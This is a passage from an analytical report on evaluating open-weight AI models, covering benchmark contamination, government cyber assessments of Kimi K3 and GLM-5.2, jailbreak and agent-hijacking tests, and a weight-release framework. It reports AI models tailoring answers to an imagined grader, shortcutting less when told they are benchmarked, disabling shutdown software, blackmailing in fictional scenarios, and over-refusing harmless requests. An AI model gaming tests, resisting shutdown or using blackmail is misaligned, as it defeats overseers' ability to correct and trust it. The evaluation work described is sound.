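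*Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes that the results depend on whether a model is already good at the type of task, regardless of whether it has seen the questions. This fits the OLMo results and suggests a problem with the arithmetic test. Long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in more than their novelty, so the failure of random rewards on them doesn't establish contamination as the cause. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Even so, Qwen2.5 models had memorised much of MATH-500, so their gains on that test can't show that a training method works. The same doubt applies to models built on Qwen2.5, including the first K2-Think, whose own training data also overlapped with its tests.

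### What new contests prevent

For MathArena, Balunović and colleagues test models on maths contests whose organisers write new problems each time and vet them for originality. They run the models within hours or days of a contest, too soon for a developer to have trained on it. They collect four answers per problem from each model, use the settings its developer recommends, and publish every answer. The leaderboard marks any model released after the contest, because its developer could have trained on the published problems.

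New exams also reveal contamination in old ones. Difficulty varies from year to year, so Balunović and colleagues calibrated against human results, assuming that a model should match roughly the same percentile of contestants each year. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results implied, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored almost 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are probably less common in training data.

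Even a new contest can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunović and colleagues found eight such problems in AIME 2025 and one in HMMT, though most were easy.

The contests are also small. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four contests with 130 problems in total, answering each problem four times. Balunović and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.4 points, which matches their formula only if each of the 520 answers counts as a separate problem. Counting each problem once gives 4.9 points. The right margin for predicting scores on new problems is somewhere in between, because a model's four answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

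By late 2025, the best models were solving nearly all answer-only contest problems except the hardest, so scores on these contests were becoming less useful for comparing them. Contests that require proofs can still distinguish between models better, but they need human graders. GPT-5 scored 38% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it made 32 attempts at each proof and chose the one it judged best. One grader estimated that models would have scored below 10% without this selection.

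### Kimi K3 and the imagined grader

A model can tailor its answers to the grader even when the problems are new. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, published in July 2026, describes this behavior based on 2,544 runs of Moonshot AI's model on biology tasks. K3's reasoning mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of runs. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

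LatchBio then compared two versions of a biosecurity test. In the first, the model had to save its answer to a file with "eval" in its name. The second removed every mention of evaluation. K3 showed signs of thinking about an evaluation in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second, so explicit mentions of evaluation were not the main cause. The second version still required the model to write "finished" to a file, and in one quoted trace K3 identified this as typical of automated tests.

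K3's speculation about the grader sometimes changed its answer. In one run, it calculated 17.49 for its top result but reported 17.45, because that fitted the answer it inferred the test's designer wanted. In another, it tried several methods to find one that reproduced a list of genes from the question. Both are poor science, but neither seems to have raised K3's scores on LatchBio's benchmarks. Runs with signs of test awareness generally scored lower and used about four times as many tokens. Difficult problems may have caused both the lower scores and the speculation.

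LatchBio found these signs by searching the traces for keywords, and calls its rates a lower bound. But the rates could also be too high, because one of its finer categories counts the phrase "required fields", which appears in one of the prompts, so a model that only restated its instructions would match. The comparison with closed models may also be uneven, because some services show only a summary of the reasoning, and LatchBio doesn't say whether it had full traces for every model. It acknowledges that other models may be just as aware of tests but less open about it.

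LatchBio reports that K3 performs roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on its benchmarks, well below what K3's coding scores suggest, and concludes that the benchmarks resist this sort of gaming. Both findings make the benchmarks look useful, and LatchBio has a commercial interest in that because it runs them.

Two independent studies tested K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but not K3 itself, and their results are mixed. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models in fictional situations that threatened their goals. K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness, compared with 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose site summarised Chow's report. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives much lower rates on different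 tasks. Eleven of its 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition, and K2.6, one of the four exceptions, was still far below 60%. Kimi models seem unusually prone to remarking on tests, though how often they do so depends heavily on the task and the detector.

Moonshot ran K3 at high or maximum reasoning effort and used three different agent systems across its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's separate tests largely agreed with the results, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, so favorable testing by the developer does not alone explain K3's high scores. But a model can do well in independent benchmarks and still be weaker in everyday use. The commentator thezvi expected this of K3 in *On Kimi K3*, written before the weights came out.

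Closed models can also behave differently under test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut this to 7%. The rate for the model's predecessor barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If that result holds up, telling such a model that it is being benchmarked could make it look more honest than it is in ordinary work.

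### What outsiders can check, and what they can't

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can rerun a model with many seeds, a generous token limit and their own answer parser. They can test it on problems written after its release, or give it only the start of old problems to see whether it has memorised the rest. The weights also allow tests that a hosted service usually doesn't, such as measuring the probability the model assigns to the official answer, or altering the layers that seem to retrieve it. If a developer releases versions from before and after a stage of training, outsiders can measure the gain by testing both under the same conditions.

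These tests are better at finding contamination than at ruling it out. A model may have learned from a translated or reworded problem, or from a worked solution, without being able to recite the original text. Searching the training data is more reliable, and the SRI Lab found the overlap in K2-Think's tests this way. But a search for exact matches will miss reworded copies.

Outsiders can answer some questions about a published score only with the developer's sample-level outputs, meaning every answer the model gave and how the developer marked it. With these, they could rescore the model without the leaked problems, count the answers that hit the token limit, or find correct answers that the parser rejected. Rerunning the model produces new answers, which may show that the score is hard to reproduce but not what went wrong the first time. To learn how many prompts and settings the developer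 tried before choosing the ones it reported, outsiders also need its records of the discarded runs.

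## What outside evaluators test

Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer decides what they may see and for how long. A bad result at this stage can still change the release. Once the weights are public, anyone can test the model without permission, but it is too late to stop the release.

### Who gives evaluators access

METR had limited access for its review of gpt-oss and ran no tests of its own. Government institutes have had more access. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are closed, and AISI describes its work with the two companies as voluntary. The Spiez Laboratory had early access to test Apertus, an open-weight model.

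After release, open models are easier to test than closed ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. To measure the full ability of closed American models, it used versions that the public can't get, with system-level safeguards switched off.

Developers sometimes pay for outside evaluations of their own models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a payment that didn't depend on the results. These are good terms for a single report, but they don't remove the incentive to please a client who might commission another.

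Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API and took no money, free computing or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. Explicitly telling it to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The testing ran from 4 to 25 October, but the model came out on 17 October, so the earlier runs were presumably on older DeepSeek models.

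Results are also of little use if nobody publishes them. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. The assessment of Kimi K3 took days.

### Kimi K3, four days before its weights

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI began hosting the model and four days before it published the weights. Moonshot could therefore have read an outside assessment while it alone still held the weights. The institutes don't say whether Moonshot gave them any special access. They updated the page on 12 August.

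They used two tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench. In it, a model gets a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that has a known flaw, along with the patch for that flaw. The model must then build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 flaws, each with 16 milestones that range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches. K3 scored 32%, or about five milestones per flaw, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

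K3 reached the highest level of ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution, on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. This result doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

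K3 finished one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have reached about step 15 on average. The best closed models finished six or seven times out of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The token limit may also affect the result, since AISI has found that raising such limits changes the capability it measures.

The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also say the simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody is defending the network, setting off an alert has no consequences, and the designers built in a path that works.

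K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests. The American models in the comparison had their system-level safeguards disabled, so the scores measure ability but not how easily a member of the public could get the same help from each model.

The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability uses ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' estimates and mostly reflects skill at writing browser exploits. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out, but its list of posts showed no follow-up as of 25 November. By then, Moonshot's best model was K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis had ranked fourth in the world in October (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*).

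### How AISI measures the gap in months

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. For each of the two open models covered, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI looked for the earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

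The gaps were larger on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that test, so the headline range slightly understates its lag. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

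Using release dates also makes the estimate coarse, because it can only fall on a month when a leading company released something. The figures "four" and "seven" therefore depend partly on Anthropic's release schedule. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about capabilities other than cyber.

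CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two institutes used different tests and covered different subjects, so both figures can be right.

AISI also compared prices, which may matter as much as the lag in months. At advertised rates, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro usually stalled well before the end.

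Commercial tests from November 2026 suggest a smaller gap. In Vals's tests on simulated corporate networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI cyber model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The Israeli company A Security ranked two open models above closed ones at finding flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, while the highest-scoring closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%. Each test application had 14 flaws, so the two scores differ by one flaw. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about how open models compare with the most capable closed ones.

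### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek in autumn 2025. The evaluation compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with leading American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security weaknesses and censorship could put developers, consumers and national security at risk. It has since evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

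The GLM-5.2 report explains how CAISI turns many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that each model has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task a difficulty $\delta_j$, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the published charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time. Two models with the same score can have quite different strengths, because the method gives each model only one ability.

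The individual scores show where GLM-5.2 falls short. The table gives percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software repairs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

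Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself. Contamination of public benchmarks could explain why the gap is bigger on the private test. But PortBench is also harder, and hard tests separate models that score similarly on easy ones.

#### Hijacking and jailbreaks

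CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email or a calendar entry. The agent fails if it carries out the attacker's task. None of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to one model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This search covered only one attacker task and one way of delivering it, which is probably why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust".

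CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks with 30 openly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working exploit with no stated criminal purpose. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would not have shown this. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so some of those answers may have been wrong.

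Evaluators have begun to write tests with questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 such questions about chemistry. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 models and found that they answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

#### Is the comparison fair?

In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models as bare weights. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between a hosted American product and a Chinese model on its own servers. But as with o3-mini's refusals, we can't tell the effect of the American models' training from the effect of their filters. CAISI had versions of some American models without those filters, and running the same questions on them would help distinguish the two effects.

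The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of release type, because every American model in the safeguard tests was closed and every Chinese one was open. Testing the bare weights of an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would show how much of the difference comes from the type of release.

CAISI took more care to make the capability tests fair. It used Z.AI's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores. It also used Z.AI's prompt for the mathematics questions, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower.

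### How Kimi K3's results changed with the setup

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the figures for Anzen Research's comparison of Moonshot's own service with the official weights running on another company's servers.

| Test | Moonshot's service, filter and reasoning on | Official weights, no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
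| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users in favour of undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

GPT-4o used blackmail in 13% of runs, so K3 looks safer than GPT-4o in one setup and more dangerous in the other. Someone who saw only the first column would also think K3 was nearly useless for harmless questions.

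The refusal rates are the easiest to explain. Moonshot's service returned blank replies to most of the harmless requests, which suggests that the filter blocked them before the model could answer. The other differences could come from the filter, the reasoning setting or the change of host. Agarwal could isolate the effect of reasoning by running the unfiltered weights again on the same host with reasoning on. Any change would then be due to the reasoning.

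It is hard to judge how much weight the audit deserves. Agarwal is the only named author, and he mentions no funder or outside reviewer. He invited Moonshot to respond on 6 August and published four days later, before receiving a reply. He describes all the logs as public, but writes elsewhere that K3's question-by-question answers on two knowledge tests are missing. In most of the blackmail runs, K3's output also included statements that it was being tested, consistent with its tendency to write as if it were being graded. The differences in the table are too large to be due to chance, so the audit is decent evidence that the setup matters, but I would not rely on any single rate in it until someone else has repeated the test.

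Agarwal used OpenAI models to grade answers to hazardous biology questions, and OpenAI revoked his access key for prohibited biological use. Other small evaluators may also lose access to the closed models they use for grading, even though they can freely download the open-weight models they test.

### Hosted service, intact download, modified model

An evaluation of an open-weight model can describe a hosted service, the weights as released, or a copy that someone has modified.

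| What the evaluator tested | What could prevent a harmful answer | Who the result is relevant to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted service | The model's training, plus the host's filters and account checks | Customers of that host | Fangcun's DeepSeek tests |
| An intact download | The model's training | People who run the weights unchanged | CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests |
| A modified model | Whatever survived the modification | People willing to alter a model or download an altered one | OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss |

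If a model behaves unsafely on a hosted service, the downloaded version usually will too, but safe behavior on the service may depend on the host's filters. K3 helped with exploits even on a hosted service, so the bare weights are unlikely to be stricter. A company can use GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks to predict how an unmodified copy will behave, but not what an attacker could do with a modified one. CAISI tested no modified copies and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

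Capability tests can understate a model's ability when the model refuses to answer, as happened with gpt-oss. Modifying a model can also damage its ability, as it did in one of FAR.AI's altered versions of R1. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do therefore has to measure compliance and ability on the same altered copy, because one version's refusal rate combined with another's test scores may not describe any actual model.

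Results from a hosted model also go out of date sooner, because the host can change its filter, its compressed version of the weights or its system prompt at any time. Two hosts can also serve the same model differently. A Security had to restrict DeepSeek to a single provider after earlier runs through another provider kept falling back to alternatives. A useful report therefore names the host and the test dates.

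## Deciding whether, when and how to release the weights

After evaluating a model, a developer still has to decide whether the results justify publishing the weights. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework for making that decision. Five of the eight authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the other three work at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. Z.AI knows the practical problems of releasing weights well, but it also has a reason to prefer rules that its own past releases satisfy.

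The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier. It adapts an earlier framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which uses identity checks, filters and oversight of how people use the models to manage medium-risk ones. A developer loses all three controls when it publishes the weights, so it has to do most of the risk management before release.

### Four dimensions and four kinds of actor

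Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, and what rules and oversight apply there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, careless ones and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, meaning those an attacker couldn't manage without.
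- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because its networks are well defended or its DNA suppliers screen orders.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much the "receiving society" can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. But published weights are available in every country at once, so a developer can't release a model to well-defended banks and withhold it from people who would attack a clinic that runs old software. The least resilient places should presumably count for most, but Tse and colleagues don't say how to weigh them against the rest.

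They also divide the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users run it unchanged and rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers have a single machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

A developer can't treat these tiers separately, because ordinary users can download altered copies that a professional team has made.

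### Why an open model should cross the threshold sooner

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Their reasons are that a closed model's host can block some misuse, open weights reach more kinds of actor, and those actors can make the model more capable with further training.

A simple formula shows how the first two reasons work. The expected number of successful misuses is

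$$H = N(1-s)\,p$$

where $N$ is the number of people who try, $s$ is the share that the host's safeguards stop, and $p$ is the chance that someone who gets through succeeds with the model's help. Suppose 1,000 people try and a host stops 95% of them, so 50 get through. With downloaded weights, all 1,000 get through. To keep $H$ the same, the open model would have to be 20 times less likely to help each of them succeed. If open release also doubled the number who try, it would have to be 40 times less likely.

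How far apart the two thresholds should be therefore depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are. If the host stopped only half of the attempts, the factor would fall from 20 to 2. FAR.AI's tests showed that some closed models are much easier to jailbreak than others, so a badly defended one should have a threshold close to an open model's. Tse and colleagues partly concede this when they say that tolerating more capability in closed models assumes effective governance by the provider.

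GLM-5.3 illustrates the third reason. According to Z.AI's documentation, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests building browser exploits, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.AI had expected some improvement but was surprised by how quickly the skill developed. GLM-5.2 was already available to download, so a well-resourced actor could in principle have made similar gains from its weights. Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 only as released would have seen less than half the score that Z.AI reached with the same base model within about two months.

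This third reason can be counted twice. If a developer has tested a maliciously fine-tuned version, the score already includes the gain from further training, and it would be a mistake to lower the threshold for that gain too. Tse and colleagues avoid this by applying their lower threshold to the model's capability as released. But they also tell developers to measure the worst case, and they don't say how the threshold should change when a developer uses that score. In that case, the threshold should still be lower than for a closed model because the host's safeguards are missing, but by less.

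### How much defenders gain

Defenders also benefit from open weights, so a threshold that ignored this would be too low. Tse and colleagues count this benefit as part of societal resilience. They suggest that thresholds could rise over time if outsiders find and fix weaknesses, provided defences improve faster than attackers' access to the models.

Z.AI has some evidence that its models are useful for defence. It worked with several Chinese security teams to run them on real software. After experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates, 2,436 vulnerabilities remained in 269 projects, the oldest dating back about 40 years. Z.AI rates 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high, which overstates the documented severity. According to an Italian analysis of *GLM-5.3*, the company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings and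 a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. Because the total came from a coordinated programme with a lot of human work, it can't show what the model would find unaided.

Z.AI announced these results two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. The results show that defenders benefit from access to a capable model, but controlled access may provide most of that benefit. Downloadable weights add the most benefit for organisations whose code or records can't leave their own machines. Those organisations couldn't use GLM-5.3 until late August.

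Defenders also need someone to write a fix for each flaw and everyone running the software to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. GLM-5.3 improved least at finding vulnerabilities, the skill defenders need most. Its score on CyberGym, which tests that skill, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitGym, which tests building working exploits, it completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Attackers need working exploits, while defenders use them mainly to prove that a flaw is serious.

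The objection is therefore a good reason to let defenders use a cyber-capable model early, but a weaker reason to give open and closed models the same threshold. It is weaker still in biology, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a program.

### Three zones and no numbers

After judging the four dimensions, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
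|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for altered versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted researchers or approved users, or hosts the model while it evaluates a weight release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspends the release and re-evaluates |

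The green zone is hard to qualify for because its criteria also apply to altered versions of the model. A high refusal rate isn't enough if someone could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

Tse and colleagues list staged release as an option for the yellow zone, where a model is tolerable only while its developer controls access, but they don't say what has to change before the final stage. That stage removes the developer's control, so the model in effect has to become green before the developer publishes the weights. This might happen because the developer finds that the model is less dangerous than it feared, or because the people at risk strengthen their defences.

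They also give no numbers. They take their red lines from the earlier framework and acknowledge that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They say the threshold should be lower than for a closed model, but not by how much. They don't say how much each of the four dimensions should count, and recommend a "holistic judgment". OpenAI gave METR much the same answer when METR asked what would count as High capability.

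Fixed numerical thresholds would go out of date, because benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and a society's defences change. But without them, two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. This is a bigger problem because the developer makes the judgement itself and usually wants to release the model. A developer could reduce the problem by writing down its own threshold before testing and publishing it with the results.

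Tse and colleagues offer a rough guide to how much testing a model needs, based on how its capability compares with that of the best closed models. Models that are more capable need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models that are about as capable need standard tests, and those that are much less capable need only light checks.

GLM-5.3 shows how hard this can be to apply. On CyberGym it scored 84.5% and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, which is effectively a tie because the margin of error on 1,507 tasks is nearly two points. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks in six hours, almost twice as many as GLM-5.3. So GLM-5.3 was level with the frontier at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Tse and colleagues don't say which result should decide the level of testing.

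### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. In the meantime, different groups had different access.

| Date | Who had access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| From 14 August | Selected security partners | The model in controlled environments, including sensitive exploit features |
| From 14 August | Paying subscribers | The hosted model, with safeguards against malicious requests |
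| From 28 August | Anyone | The weights |

This differs somewhat from the account by Tse and colleagues, who say that vetted partners evaluated the model first and that wider access followed. Subscribers could already use it on launch day, according to Zaobao's *智谱发布GLM5.3 称编程能力接近Fable 5*, and plans started at 118 yuan a month. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Z.AI's API, its coding subscription and its ZCode software as the initial routes. (Z.AI's release notes, *New Released*, date the model to 18 August, which may be when API access became general.)

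Both accounts can probably be true. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI kept the most sensitive exploit features for its partners. Some security teams had also used the model before launch. After 14 August, Z.AI therefore staged access to particular features and to the weights, while the general public could use the rest of the model from the start.

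#### What the two weeks of testing found

Li Zixuan, who heads Z.AI, said the company added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities, according to a Chinese news report. Z.AI also said it would use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards.

Z.AI's documents describe the model's capabilities in detail but not the results of this evaluation. The documentation and the model card for *GLM-5.3* give scores on three cyber benchmarks, but no refusal rate, jailbreak result or test of an altered copy. The card accompanies the weights published on 28 August, but its CyberGym score is the one Z.AI announced on 14 August. Either Z.AI did not rerun the test, or its changes did not affect the score. Readers also can't tell whether the new safeguards are in the weights or only in the hosted service. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* points out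 that nobody has independently certified Z.AI's results.

It is also unclear what allowed the release to go ahead. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only once safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Their source is a Z.AI post from 14 August, when the evaluation still had two weeks to run, so it can only describe the plan. Z.AI contributed to the framework and would know what happened afterwards, but it has not published a test that the model had to pass. It set the release date before the evaluation finished and kept to it, which could mean either that the model passed easily or that no result could have stopped the release.

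The safeguards did not survive in the altered copy that Anthropic later tested, but two weeks of hardening could still have made the unaltered model safer for ordinary users.

#### What the licence adds

Z.AI's licence for the GLM-5.3 weights also sets a condition for companies that offer the model to others as a service. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any twelve months, it must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review covers, according to an analysis of the licence. The condition applies to the largest cloud companies, which are probably the most likely to run filters and check accounts anyway. Smaller hosts are exempt, presumably including the start-up that launched a version with fewer safeguards within a month.

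Z.AI was less cautious with a smaller model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash, which its release notes listed on 26 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, and that people had already used the model on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. The release note describes the model's vision, coding and office skills but mentions no cyber tests. GLM-5.3-Flash may be much weaker at hacking than the full model, but a cautious release of one model achieves less if a related one is released without the same checks.

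eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Wagner later gave feedback on the framework, so he isn't a disinterested observer. Still, by giving its reason publicly, Z.AI made it easier for outsiders to ask for the results and for the same care with its next model.

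### Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and the reasons for hosting first

Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, also became available as a hosted service before its weights did. It is unclear whether safety was a reason for either delay.

Hosting a model before releasing its weights is poor evidence of a safety motive, because developers have other reasons to do it. They can earn money while nobody else can sell access to the model, fix faults in the software that runs it, and learn what customers want. Z.AI followed the same order with GLM-5.2, which it gave to paying subscribers on 13 June, before it released the weights, according to Dataconomy. Z.AI would probably have hosted GLM-5.3 first for a short time even without the safety evaluation, though perhaps not for two weeks.

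The length of the delay doesn't help much either, since 11 and 14 days are nearly the same. Better evidence would be a named risk, a test for it, and a result that could postpone the release. Z.AI named the risk and said it ran tests, but published no such result. For Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, I would treat the delay as part of an ordinary product launch unless the developers show otherwise.

Delaying the release of weights can be useful whatever the reason. The delay with Kimi K3 gave British and American government testers time to publish their assessment before the weights came out, though Moonshot still went ahead with the release.

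Releasing GLM-5.3's weights probably gave attackers a new capability, at least those able to run a model with 753 billion parameters, even though Kimi K3's weights were already public. In Z.AI's own results on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36. Part of that gap is speed, because Z.AI assumed that GLM-5.3 generates 115 tokens per second and Kimi K3 only 40. A fairer comparison gives Kimi K3 six hours, so that each model can generate somewhat more than 800,000 tokens. Kimi K3 then completes 70 tasks, still fewer than GLM-5.3's 105.

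### One model through the three zones

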